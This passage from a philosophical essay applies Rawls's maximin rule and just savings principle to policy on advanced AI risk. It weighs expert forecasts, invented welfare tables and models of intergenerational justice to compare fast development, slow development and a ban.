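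Experts are also raising their forecasts for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that, within nine months, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact in 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Faster progress brings the world closer to the scenario in which the same kind of expert sees five times as much risk, though one early result doesn't discredit the panel.

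In Kauk's own study, 241 language models answered the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten of them fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This consistency adds little or no independent evidence for settling the disagreement, because the models learned from human writing, which includes the published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters.

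### Knightian uncertainty or a wide range

Few of the people in these surveys seem to face complete Knightian uncertainty, because they can place the chance of catastrophe within a range, though a very wide one. Hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks catastrophe is certain, and many would be surprised if the chance were above 90 percent.

A single probability can conceal how wide the uncertainty is. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Someone asked for the probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But the evidence guarantees a star on only one of the six sides and rules it out on only two. Lohn calls the 1/6 the "belief" in a star and the 4/6 not ruled out its "plausibility", and the gap between them measures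 ignorance.

In the same way, two experts can both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and mean different things. One has strong evidence on both sides and is 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. The other has almost no evidence, and is 0.1 percent certain that it will happen, 0.3 percent certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. Both arrive at 25 percent because their evidence is three to one against a catastrophe, but the second expert's plausibility is 99.7 percent. Rawls's condition fits the second expert much better than the first, and Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance.

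Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues go further in *Dark Speculation* (2025), arguing that AI risk lies beyond Knightian uncertainty because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong. A drug regulator already knows to look for harms such as liver damage and only has to find out how often a new drug causes them. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for advanced AI. The researchers propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance, where the US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios for AI, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

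Maximin usually can't be applied when the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, but this may be less of a problem here. The rule requires only the worst outcome of each option, and people can name extinction as a possible result of fast development without knowing every way it could happen. The incomplete list matters more for restraint, because a government that bans advanced AI may have overlooked the ban's worst possible outcome.

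The stakes determine whether the range of estimates is too wide for expected value to guide the choice. Suppose that restraint would remove the risk entirely, and that a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the gains from fast development are good. Expected value then favours restraint whenever the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.1 percent. Even the sceptics' figure of 0.12 percent is just above that threshold, so the disagreement hardly matters. If a catastrophe is only 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8 percent. Maximin is needed only in cases like the second, where the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

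Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the figure of 1,000. They compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God, because if the loss is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any policy. The objection has force against people who count a vast number of possible future lives, but less against someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive.

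### The same ignorance, opposite policies

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the probabilities are poor, yet they disagree completely about what to do.

Tokson wants regulation now. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. This is partly because they think that if reasonable people can reject a belief, a government has no business restricting anyone's freedom on the strength of it, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the numbers behind them. Tokson replies that this principle would rule out much of existing law.

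Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody foresaw, so society should accept that some harm is inevitable and arrange for redress and insurance afterwards. This seems sensible for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but it does not work for extinction, because there would be no survivors to compensate and no insurers to pay them.

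Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. One of its readers, Aryeh Englander, asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restrictions are "likely to increase" existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know this.

Englander is right that ignorance alone doesn't favour any policy, and the point applies to Tokson as well. Each writer adds a view about who bears the burden of proof, and their conclusions depend mostly on that view. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants to limit freedom. Rawls also cared about justifying decisions to other people, but took this as a reason not to gamble on doubtful estimates. Under maximin, the burden falls on whoever wants to run the risk. To defend that, its supporters need the other two conditions to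 hold.

### What people would give up

Sunstein's main doubt about applying maximin to AI is that it would sacrifice large gains, and this doubt also applies to gains that nobody can predict. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, points out that some technologies offer "miracles", which are extremely good outcomes whose probability is low or unknown. If an unknown chance of disaster is a reason to hold back a technology, an unknown chance that it will cure cancer seems to be a reason to develop it.

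The legal scholar Arden Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, had made a similar argument about regulation in general. Policymakers have a large literature on catastrophes and almost nothing on what Rowell calls "wonders", such as an end to mosquito-borne disease. She attributes this partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. Loss aversion explains why worst cases get more attention but does not justify giving them more. Someone who looked only at best cases would choose fast development, whose best case scores 90 in the table of AI policies, as confidently as a follower of maximin chooses the ban.

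Some of AI's benefits had arrived by late 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert estimated that American adults who use chatbots would want about $450, on average, to give them up for a month. The medical benefits that would weigh most in this argument still lie ahead. The institute asked its panel about them in June and July 2026, again for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

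| Measure | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

People care more than "very little, if anything" about these gains. Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much against the three diseases in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems keep death tolls high. But even a fraction of the difference would save hundreds of thousands of lives a year.

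The best reply is that slower development would still deliver some of AI's benefits, though critics often compare a future full of them with one that has none. On the table's forecasts, the slow world achieves roughly 40 percent of the rapid world's improvement on both measures, and the rest might come later. If a cure arrives in 2060 instead of 2045, the delay is a serious loss to anyone who dies in between, but humanity still gets the cure, which it never would if it went extinct. This asymmetry between miracles and catastrophes doesn't depend on loss aversion.

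The reply is limited because the forecasters described worlds in which AI happens to progress slowly, not the effects of a law, and some of the improvement in the slow world would have happened without AI. The reply also supports some kinds of restraint more than others. In the invented table of AI policies, fast development that goes well is worth 10 points more than slow conditional development, but 40 points more than a ban. The little-to-gain condition is therefore closest to being met when the alternative is slow development, and it fits worst for a ban, which is the option that ranks best under maximin.

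Whether life with today's technology is a good enough minimum also depends on who is choosing. A healthy person in a rich country might think it is, but someone with drug-resistant tuberculosis would not. The panel expected average life satisfaction around the world to stay almost flat even if AI progress is rapid, but that forecast may understate the gains because surveys of life satisfaction don't count people who died.

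### Which outcomes nobody could accept

Rawls's remaining condition concerns outcomes that a person "can hardly accept". Extinction qualifies on almost any view. So does a permanent loss of control to AI systems that are indifferent to people, though someone might accept losing control to systems that treated people well. Mass death followed by recovery also qualifies, since those who die would not benefit from the recovery.

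Many of the harms that forecasters consider most likely are much too small to support the case for maximin. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Such an event would be terrible, but societies live with technologies that cause accidents on this scale, and ordinary regulation and insurance can deal with them.

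Political outcomes are harder to classify because they may count against restraining AI as well as for it. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Rawls's example of an intolerable outcome was serfdom, so a lasting loss of basic liberties also counts as intolerable. But an effective ban on advanced AI would require governments to monitor who buys computing hardware and how they use it, perhaps for decades, and a government with those powers could misuse them.

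Restraint also leaves the world exposed to other catastrophes. If AI progress is slow, the same experts attribute only about 30 percent of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. The rest comes from other causes, and advanced AI might help people to prevent some of them. Suppose the table of AI policies had a third state, in which a pandemic threatens to kill everyone. If AI made no difference to the pandemic, all three policies would have a worst outcome of 0, and maximin could not choose between them. Leximin would compare their second-worst outcomes and still pick the ban. But suppose more advanced AI gave people a better chance of stopping the pandemic:

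| Option | AI proves controllable | AI proves uncontrollable | Pandemic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 90 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Slow conditional development | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Ban | 50 | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin now favors slow conditional development. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and someone who thinks AI would make pandemics more likely by helping people design viruses could reverse them. But they show that maximin doesn't support a ban just because developing AI could have an unacceptable outcome. Supporters of a ban also have to argue that its worst case is better than that of slow development, which requires evidence about pandemics and politics as well as AI.

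### A verdict on each condition

AI meets Rawls's condition about probabilities, which requires good reason to distrust the estimates, but not the stricter standard of complete Knightian uncertainty. Credible estimates of the risk run from about 0.1 percent to tens of percent, depending on who is asked and what they assume governments will do. A range that wide makes a precise expected-value calculation misleading, but it does not justify ignoring likelihood altogether.

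Taken literally, the condition about gains fails. It comes closest to holding for a moderate slowdown that delays benefits without forfeiting them, and is furthest from holding for a permanent ban. Fast development clearly has outcomes that nobody could accept, but some forms of restraint may too. So AI is not the model case for maximin that Rawls described.

Strong precautions may still be right. Sunstein calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but lists circumstances in which eliminating the worst case makes sense. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer, because the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the benefits. A government that accepted the experts' 10 percent estimate for rapid progress could defend restraint without maximin, on the ground that the worst case is fairly likely.

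Sunstein concludes that when the probabilities are truly unknown, strong protective measures are reasonable if the possible catastrophe is genuine and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples and accepts that people may take too many precautions.

Whether waiting is imprudent depends on what people could learn in time. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and push governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, governments can start with light rules and tighten them later. But there might be no warning before an AI system took control, and a government that waited for proof would then get it too late to act. Experts have also had to revise their expectations upward within months, so the time left for learning may be shorter than they think. Delaying regulation uses up that time,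 though slowing development would give researchers more of it.

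## What Rawls's theory requires between generations

The argument for restraint gives priority to the worst-off generation. Rawls's difference principle gives priority to the worst-off members of a society, but he considered applying it between generations and rejected the idea, although economists often call that rule "Rawlsian". He had a separate principle for what each generation owes the next, and it leads to a different argument about AI.

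### Why maximin would forbid saving

In Rawls's broad sense of saving, a generation saves when it consumes less than it could and leaves more machines, knowledge and skills to its successors. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) uses invented living standards to show what maximin implies. The first two rows below use Picchio's figures, and the third adds a generation that uses up what it inherited.

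| Policy | First generation | Second | Third | Worst-off generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Saving | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Using up the inheritance | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Under maximin, the best policy is no saving, because each of the other two leaves some generation with only 1. This would be true even if saving gave the third generation 500 instead of 5, since the first would still have only 1. Maximin also rules out the first generation using up its inheritance, so living standards stay where they started. As Simmons (1975) noted in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, an economy that begins in poverty is then "doomed to poverty".

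Within one society, the difference principle can justify large incomes for some people because those incomes can help the worst off, for instance through taxes. But the third generation cannot send any of its 5 back to the first, so Rawls concluded that the difference principle does not apply to saving. Kant had found it disconcerting that early generations should work on a building that only the last would live in. Rawls thought this feeling was natural but misplaced, because benefits flow only forwards in time. That is a fact of nature, and justice concerns what institutions do about it.

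Picchio credits the no-saving result to Kenneth Arrow, who reviewed Rawls's book in 1973. According to HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice*, Jan Tinbergen had alluded to it in 1960, and Robert Solow did so in 1974. The result assumes that technology and population stay the same. If better technology will make later generations richer anyway, maximin requires the first generation to consume some of its capital. If generations overlap, maximin can still allow some saving, because people who save when young may get part of the benefit when they are old.

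Arrow and Partha Dasgupta also asked whether maximin would work better if parents cared about their children's welfare. Parents would then have a reason to save. But as Suga and Udagawa report in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, Arrow found that living standards would rise and fall in a saw-tooth pattern, and Dasgupta found that the plan would be inconsistent over time. Each generation cares most about its nearest descendants, so the third generation may have reason to abandon the plan that the first made for it. Guillermo Calvo showed in 1978 that a consistent plan is possible in a standard growth model, but that leaves Arrow's doubt about whether a saw-tooth pattern matches anybody's idea of justice.

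The no-saving result matters for AI because restraint, like saving, means giving up benefits now for people later. If the present generation is the worst off, maximin forbids that sacrifice, unless a possible catastrophe would make some later generation even worse off.

### The just savings principle

Rawls wanted something between no saving and the very heavy saving that utilitarianism can require. If only total welfare counts, benefits to enormous later populations can justify great hardship for poor people now. Mogensen (2020), in *The Good News About Just Saving*, cites a model by Arrow in which the present generation should save at least two-thirds of what it produces.

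Under Rawls's just savings principle, each generation must preserve the gains of culture, maintain just institutions and add a suitable amount of capital. Capital includes the knowledge and skills that make just institutions possible, as well as factories. A poor society should save at a low rate and a richer one at a higher rate. Rawls gave no figures, but he suggested that people ask how much they would set aside for their children and how much they would feel entitled to claim from their parents, and settle on a rate that seems fair from both sides.

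The duty to accumulate ends once just institutions are firmly established. After that, a society has to maintain them and their material base, but it need not make later generations any richer. In Picchio's example, living standards rise from 1 to 3 to 5 and can then stay at 5 for ever. Rawls did not think a just society had to be especially wealthy. Beyond some point, he expected more wealth to be "a meaningless distraction at best". Citizens may save more for grand projects, but justice doesn't require it.

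The savings principle also limits the difference principle. A government should raise the prospects of its poorest citizens as far as it can, but only after setting aside what the savings principle requires. Rawls denied that people count for less merely because they live later. He warned that voters could commit "grave offenses against other generations" by causing irreversible damage, and thought such decisions were more open to question because the victims were absent.

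### Why anyone would agree to save

Rawls derived his principles from the original position, so he had to explain why the parties, the people choosing there, would agree to save for later generations. They know that they all belong to one generation, though not which one, and each wants as much as possible for themselves. They cannot change whether earlier generations saved, and either way they do better by consuming everything.

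In 1971 Rawls solved this problem by changing the parties' motives, asking readers to think of them as representing family lines and caring about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English objected in 1977 that this assumption built the conclusion into the premises. The assumption also left the savings rate undetermined, because Rawls had not said how strongly the parties cared about their descendants, and it did not fit people without children.

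English pointed out that Rawls's thought experiment already assumes that everyone follows the principles the parties choose. If "everyone" includes other generations, parties who choose to save can expect that their predecessors saved for them, so saving need not be against their interests. Rawls later dropped the family lines and adopted this approach. In his final version, the parties choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. He credited the idea to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledged that English had reached it independently.

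The first generation still has a complaint, because it saves and inherits nothing in return. Picchio replies that the parties should use maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Picchio considers this reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is a lot to gain above the guaranteed level, and there is no outcome that people can hardly accept. The last two conditions reverse Rawls's conditions for maximin. They seem to hold in the savings example, since dropping from 2 to 1 is bearable and the parties might end up with 5.

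But maximax doesn't lead to Rawls's end point. The best outcome is always better if growth continues, so Picchio concludes that the parties would require each generation to leave the next at least slightly richer. One objection is that maximax would then keep every earlier generation at 1 so that the last could enjoy a fortune. Picchio answers that the parties can't imagine themselves as the last generation, because Rawls thinks of society as continuing indefinitely. Picchio thinks that Rawls's theory would need radical revision if people knew they were the last generation, for example because an asteroid was coming.

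Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, raise a more basic problem with Rawls's final version. How much people save affects how they live, whom they meet and when they have children, and so who is born later. Someone who is glad to be alive might want earlier generations to have acted exactly as they did, however unjustly, because otherwise that person would never have been born.

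They also describe a case in which the first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation can live much better than the first ever could. If the parties think their choice determines which of these happens, they can reason that they already exist, whereas later people will exist only if the parties choose to save. So the parties must be the first generation, and they do best by consuming everything. The thought experiment would then imply that it is just for the first generation to be the last.

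Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution is to treat the parties' choice as evidence about what people do, not a cause of it. The parties then follow evidential decision theory, which tells people to choose the option they would most like to learn they will choose. If the parties choose a principle that requires saving, they learn that their ancestors saved too, because everyone complies with just principles. If they choose not to save, they learn that they have inherited little. Their choice doesn't change the past, but learning that their ancestors saved is better news. The parties also can no longer infer that they belong to the first generation, because their choice doesn't bring anyone into existence.

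Mogensen argues that Rawls needed something like this adjustment all along, though it may look like another one made for convenience. Rawls ignored the possibility of disagreement among the parties because they are in identical positions and each can expect the others to make the same choice. Mogensen thinks this is hard to justify unless each party treats their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose.

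The repaired thought experiment does not clearly lead back to the just savings principle. Gustafsson and Mogensen assume that the parties maximise expected utility, and conclude that they would choose the option with the highest expected average well-being. In one of their examples, the average is 5 if the first generation does not save. If it saves, it gets 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation will exist and get 13. The average is 7 if the second generation exists and 1 if it doesn't, so the expected average is 4 and the parties would not save. If a second generation were likely enough, they would. Unlike Rawls's principle, this rule sets no point at which a society has saved enough.

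### What the savings principle implies for AI

A generation that caused human extinction would fail to pass on just institutions. It would also fail if it permanently lost control to AI systems, even if people still lived in comfort, because citizens could no longer govern themselves. The case of mass death followed by recovery is less clear, but a disaster on that scale could destroy just institutions for generations. So under Rawls's principle, people today have a duty to avoid all three kinds of AI catastrophe.

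The present generation has no matching duty to give later generations the riches that AI might bring. If a society's just institutions are secure, nobody can defend gambling with them by saying that justice requires ever greater wealth for posterity. This asymmetry does not depend on the claim that people care little for further gains, because later generations are not entitled to those gains as a matter of justice, even if they care a great deal about them.

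Picchio would dispute the end point, but that doesn't support the case for fast development. The argument for continual growth relies on maximax, which Picchio allows only where there is no outcome that people can hardly accept. Growth from a technology with a realistic chance of causing extinction fails that condition. Slower and safer growth could also meet a duty to leave the next generation slightly richer.

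The rule about average well-being gives a less reliable reason to avoid extinction. If two generations have living standards of 1 and 3, and a third would have had 5, dying out before the third lowers the average from 3 to 2. But if the third would have had 2, losing it leaves the average unchanged. Someone who defends restraint on this basis has to argue that later people would live better than earlier ones, or point to the harm that a catastrophe does to the people it kills. Rawls's duty to preserve just institutions doesn't depend on how rich later generations would be.

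The duty sets a minimum, so it can lead to a different choice from maximin. Suppose just institutions need a score of at least 40 on the invented scale for AI policies. The ban meets this minimum because its worst outcome scores 45. Slow conditional development falls short if AI proves uncontrollable, when it scores only 20. If better safety rules raised that score to 42, the ban would still be the maximin choice, but both policies would meet the minimum. People could then prefer slow development because it scores 80 if AI proves controllable.

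Many societies are too poor or too badly governed to have secure just institutions. In Rawls's theory, saving and growth are still duties there, and AI might help to fulfil them. Within the present generation, the difference principle favours using AI to improve the lives of the poorest, but only in ways that the savings principle permits.

The savings principle rules out a policy that is certain to destroy just institutions. The largest gap is that Rawls did not say what the principle implies about a policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. If any chance violated the duty, almost no generation could comply, but if some chance is acceptable, people need another rule for deciding how much.

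### Existential risk in the original position

Porter and Gibbons note in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Rawls never discussed existential risk and seems to have expected economic and technological progress to continue indefinitely. They define an existential catastrophe as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and use two capacities that Rawls considered fundamental: a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. Their definition therefore includes permanent oppression as well as extinction.

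The argument begins with Rawls's final account of saving, in which the parties must choose principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. No generation would want its predecessors to have been careless with its existence, so the parties would want each generation to do what it reasonably can to reduce existential risk.

Porter and Gibbons also draw on a principle that Rawls mentioned only briefly. It requires that citizens' basic needs be met, at least enough for them to understand and use their rights. Rawls gave it priority even over the basic liberties, because freedom of speech is of little use to someone who is starving. An existential catastrophe would kill people or leave their basic needs unmet, so Porter and Gibbons conclude that reducing this risk would be among the parties' most important concerns.

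Porter and Gibbons add that the parties would care about existential risk even if they thought only about their own generation. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at roughly 1 in 6. Porter and Gibbons argue that even if the risk were a tenth of that, no generation would want principles that made it harder to protect itself. They conclude from all this that the parties have some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to allow experiments with liberal but non-democratic governments.

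The argument could also face the familiar objection that it seems odd to say a catastrophe wrongs people whom it prevents from ever existing. Porter and Gibbons answer that Rawls's duties between generations come from the idea of society as fair cooperation over time, not from harm to identifiable individuals. On this view, a generation that passes on ever greater dangers is not cooperating fairly.

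All this supports a strong concern with existential risk in general, but it is harder to apply to AI because the parties may rely only on general facts that are "well established and not controversial". Porter and Gibbons think that asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet this standard, but they say the status of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, is disputed. So the parties can know that humans could destroy themselves, but they cannot simply assume that advanced AI might be the cause.

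A defender could reply that experts disagree mainly about how large the risk is, and Porter and Gibbons say that the parties don't need to know exact probabilities. But some experts think the chance of an AI catastrophe is negligible, which is close to denying that the risk exists. Another reply is that the disagreement is itself an established fact, since nobody disputes that many AI researchers take the danger seriously. If that were enough, though, the parties could consider almost any danger that worried a sizeable group of experts, and the restriction would exclude very little.

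A better answer is that the parties don't have to settle the matter. The original position is only the first of four stages in Rawls's theory. In later stages, delegates write a constitution and legislators pass laws, knowing more about their own society. The parties could agree on a general duty to reduce serious existential risks, and legislators could then decide whether AI is one of them. Legislators could also regulate AI if it made a well-established danger, such as engineered pandemics, more likely.

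The restriction to uncontroversial facts also applies to AI's benefits. If the parties cannot assume that advanced AI might cause extinction, they cannot assume that it will cure most diseases or end poverty either. Legislators would have to weigh the risk against the benefits, and the basic-needs principle can support either side. Reducing the risk of extinction protects everyone's basic needs, but some people alive now lack clean water or die of treatable diseases. If faster AI development would help them soon, the principle also gives legislators a reason to allow it.

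## Which generation is worst off when catastrophe is possible

People can apply Rawls's savings principle without ranking generations, because it only requires each generation to pass on just institutions. The argument for restraint does need a ranking, because it claims that if fast development ends in catastrophe, some generation fares worse than any generation would under restraint. Whether this is true depends on three things the phrase "worst-off generation" leaves open: what people are comparing, whether a generation that never exists counts, and whether the comparison uses expected welfare or the welfare people would actually have.

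### Five futures for three generations

The table gives invented levels of average lifetime welfare for three successive generations. Zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. To keep the example simple, restraint has only one outcome, while fast development could lead to any of the other four.

| Future | First generation | Second | Third | Lowest, existing generations only | Lowest, absent generations count as 0 |
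|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 50 | 52 | 54 | 50 | 50 |
| AI succeeds | 55 | 90 | 120 | 55 | 55 |
| Early extinction | 20 | none | none | 20 | 0 |
| Lasting loss of control | 55 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Painless extinction after the first generation | 55 | none | none | 55 | 0 |

In early extinction, AI kills the first generation partway through its life. In painless extinction, the first generation lives comfortably to old age but has no children.

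If only existing generations count, painless extinction scores 55 and restraint scores 50, so maximin ranks extinction above restraint, even though three generations would live decent lives under restraint. If generations that never exist count as zero, the score for painless extinction drops to 0 and maximin ranks restraint higher.

If we take loss of control seriously, restraint has the better worst case with or without this convention, because fast development could leave the third generation at 5. The convention does matter a great deal to someone who thinks extinction is the real danger. If painless extinction were the only way fast development could go wrong, and we counted only generations that exist, the worst outcome of fast development would be 55, and maximin would favour it over restraint.

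### What to compare

Lifetime welfare is one possible measure. Others are resources, such as the primary goods Rawls used, and length of life.

| Generation | Lifetime welfare | Average length of life | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, under restraint | 50 | 80 years | $20,000 |
| First, in early extinction | 20 | 40 years | $22,000 |
| Third, after loss of control | 5 | 85 years | $60,000 |

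Each column has a different worst-off generation. The third generation after loss of control has the lowest welfare. Its members have long and prosperous lives but no say in anything important. The generation that AI kills has the shortest lives, and the generation living under restraint has the lowest yearly income. If nobody in the other two futures earned less than $22,000, maximin applied to yearly income would favour fast development even if that development were certain to end in one of these disasters.

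That is a good reason not to use yearly income. Lifetime income does somewhat better, since it is $1.6 million under restraint and $880,000 in early extinction, but it still doesn't capture what is wrong with losing control. Rawls's measure includes basic liberties as well as income, so it would reflect both disasters.

Averages also hide differences within a generation. The first generation's 50 under restraint combines healthy children with people who will die waiting for a treatment. Some critics of delay think today's old and sick are the worst off of all.

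### Generations that never exist

The obvious objection to counting absent generations as zero is that priority for the worst off is supposed to be priority for someone, and a person who never exists has no life that could go badly.

But leaving absent generations out has the strange result that a planner who cares only about the worst-off generation has no reason to make any sacrifice for humanity's survival. Adding a generation can lower the minimum level of welfare or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it.

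Counting absent generations as zero also fails to separate policies once we look beyond the table's three generations. Humanity will presumably die out eventually under any policy, so every policy is followed by generations that never exist. The lowest level is then 0 under all of them, and maximin ranks them equally. The rule works only over a fixed number of generations. Even then it gives survival extreme priority, since it ranks three generations at a level of 1 above a single generation at 55.

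A less drastic convention assigns absent generations some critical level above zero. At a critical level of 30, the lowest level in painless extinction is 30, which is worse than restraint but better than early extinction at 20 or loss of control at 5. At a critical level of zero, either kind of extinction is worse than loss of control. Restraint is better than painless extinction at any critical level below 50. So in this example, a defender of restraint needs to claim only that the absence of a generation counts as worse than its living at 50, which doesn't require a full theory of non-existence.

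### Expected and actual levels

Suppose that fast development either succeeds or ends in lasting loss of control, and that loss of control has a probability of 10 percent. The first generation gets 55 in both cases. The second can expect 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 15 = 82.5, and the third 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 5 = 108.5. By these expected levels, the first generation is the worst off, but its 55 is still higher than the 50 under restraint.

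The comparison changes if people first find the worst-off generation in each future and then average across the futures. If AI succeeds, the worst-off generation is the first, at 55. If people lose control of it, the worst-off is the third, at 5. The average is 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 5 = 50, the same as under restraint.

In the notation of the decision problem, the two procedures are:

lowest expected level: min_g Σₛ P(s) × w(g, a, s)

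expected lowest level: Σₛ P(s) × min_g w(g, a, s)

Maximin applied to states as well as generations does not use probabilities. The next table shows how likely the bad outcome has to be before each rule favours restraint, assuming fast development otherwise succeeds.

| Bad outcome | Lowest expected level | Expected lowest level | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | above 53% | above 10% | any probability |
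| Early extinction, existing generations only | above 14% | above 14% | any probability |
| Early extinction, absences count as 0 | above 14% | above 9% | any probability |
| Painless extinction, existing generations only | never | never | never |
| Painless extinction, absences count as 0 | above 44% | above 9% | any probability |

All of these rules give priority to the worst-off generation. For loss of control, they disagree about whether a 20 percent risk is acceptable.

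A good argument against using expected levels for later generations is that the people born after AI succeeds would almost certainly be different from the people born after humanity loses control, so nobody faces an expected level of 108.5. Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, build this idea into their method. They treat a future person with an even chance of a good or a bad life as two possible people, each with a 50 percent chance of existing. An expected level therefore averages one person's bad life with another person's good life. The argument is weaker for people already alive, because the same person faces both possibilities.

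### A planner who cannot prevent extinction

Economists have studied what a planner should do if humanity might die out at any date. *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain* (Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, 2010) assumes that the planner cannot change the probability of extinction. *Intergenerational and international equity in a warming planet* (Roemer, 2011) sets out the planner's problem. The planner chooses a path of welfare levels, and the date after which the world ends is random. The planner scores each combination of path and date, then picks the path with the highest expected score.

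A utilitarian planner judges an outcome by the total welfare of everyone who lived, while a Rawlsian planner judges it by the welfare of the worst-off generation. The Rawlsian planner therefore compares only generations that actually exist.

In a "cake-eating" economy, where generations share a fixed stock of resources and produce nothing, Llavador and colleagues found that the utilitarian and Rawlsian planners recommend the same division. Let q be the probability that humanity survives from one generation to the next. The utilitarian planner weights generation t's welfare by the probability that it exists, qᵗ⁻¹, so the best division gives later generations less. When welfare declines in this way, the worst-off generation is always the last one to live. The Rawlsian planner therefore weights generation t's welfare by the probability that it is the last, (1 − q)qᵗ⁻¹, which is the utilitarian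 weight multiplied by a constant. If q is 0.9, the utilitarian weights for the first three generations are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the Rawlsian weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. Both planners choose the same division because their weights are in the same proportions.

In an economy with education and capital, the utilitarian and Rawlsian planners generally recommend different paths. On any path, the worst-off generation's welfare is at most the last generation's, so the Rawlsian planner's expected score is at most (1 − q) times the utilitarian's. It equals that bound if welfare never rises. So if welfare never rises on the utilitarian's preferred path, that path is also optimal for the Rawlsian planner. If production makes growth worthwhile, the utilitarian asks early generations to save, and the Rawlsian planner objects because those generations are then the worst off, which is the no-saving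 problem again.

The researchers also considered a Rawlsian planner who corrects for population size. In a growing economy, expected total welfare can become infinite, so a utilitarian planner has no best plan. They proved that in that case this Rawlsian planner should plan as though humanity were certain to survive.

None of this settles what to do about AI, where the choice of policy is supposed to change the risk. A Rawlsian planner who could postpone extinction would see no reason to, because adding more generations can't raise the minimum. Correcting for population helps, and a simple way to do so is to multiply the lowest level by the number of generations that live. Restraint then scores 3 × 50 = 150, painless extinction 55 and loss of control 15.

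### Weighting people by rank

Asheim and Zuber look for a middle way between the heavy saving that utilitarianism can require and the ban on saving that follows from maximin.

Their alternative arranges everyone who might ever live in a line, from worst off to best off. Each person takes up a length of the line equal to their probability of existing. A person's weight in the total depends on their place in the line, and weights shrink steadily from the worst-off end. The value of a policy is

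W = ∫₀^ν e^(−δρ) [u(x(ρ)) − u(c)] dρ

Here ρ is a position in the line, x(ρ) is the welfare of the person there, and ν is the expected number of people. The function u turns welfare into utility, c is the critical level, and δ sets how fast the weights shrink. Weights depend on people's welfare regardless of when they live, so the rule discounts the welfare of later generations only while they are better off than the present one. If later generations would be worse off, they get the larger weights.

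In the AI example, suppose that each generation is one person, utility equals welfare, and the critical level is zero. Generations are ranked from worst off to best off, and each counts half as much as the one before. Restraint is then worth 50 + 26 + 13.5 = 89.5, lasting loss of control is worth 5 + 7.5 + 13.75 = 26.25, and painless extinction is worth 55. Restraint therefore beats extinction without any special entry for absent generations. Extinction would rank higher only if each generation counted for less than about 9 percent of the one before.

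The results therefore depend heavily on how fast the weights shrink. Asheim and Zuber (2014) showed in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* that an earlier version of the rule, without risk, ranges from a form of utilitarianism at one extreme to a version of leximin at the other.

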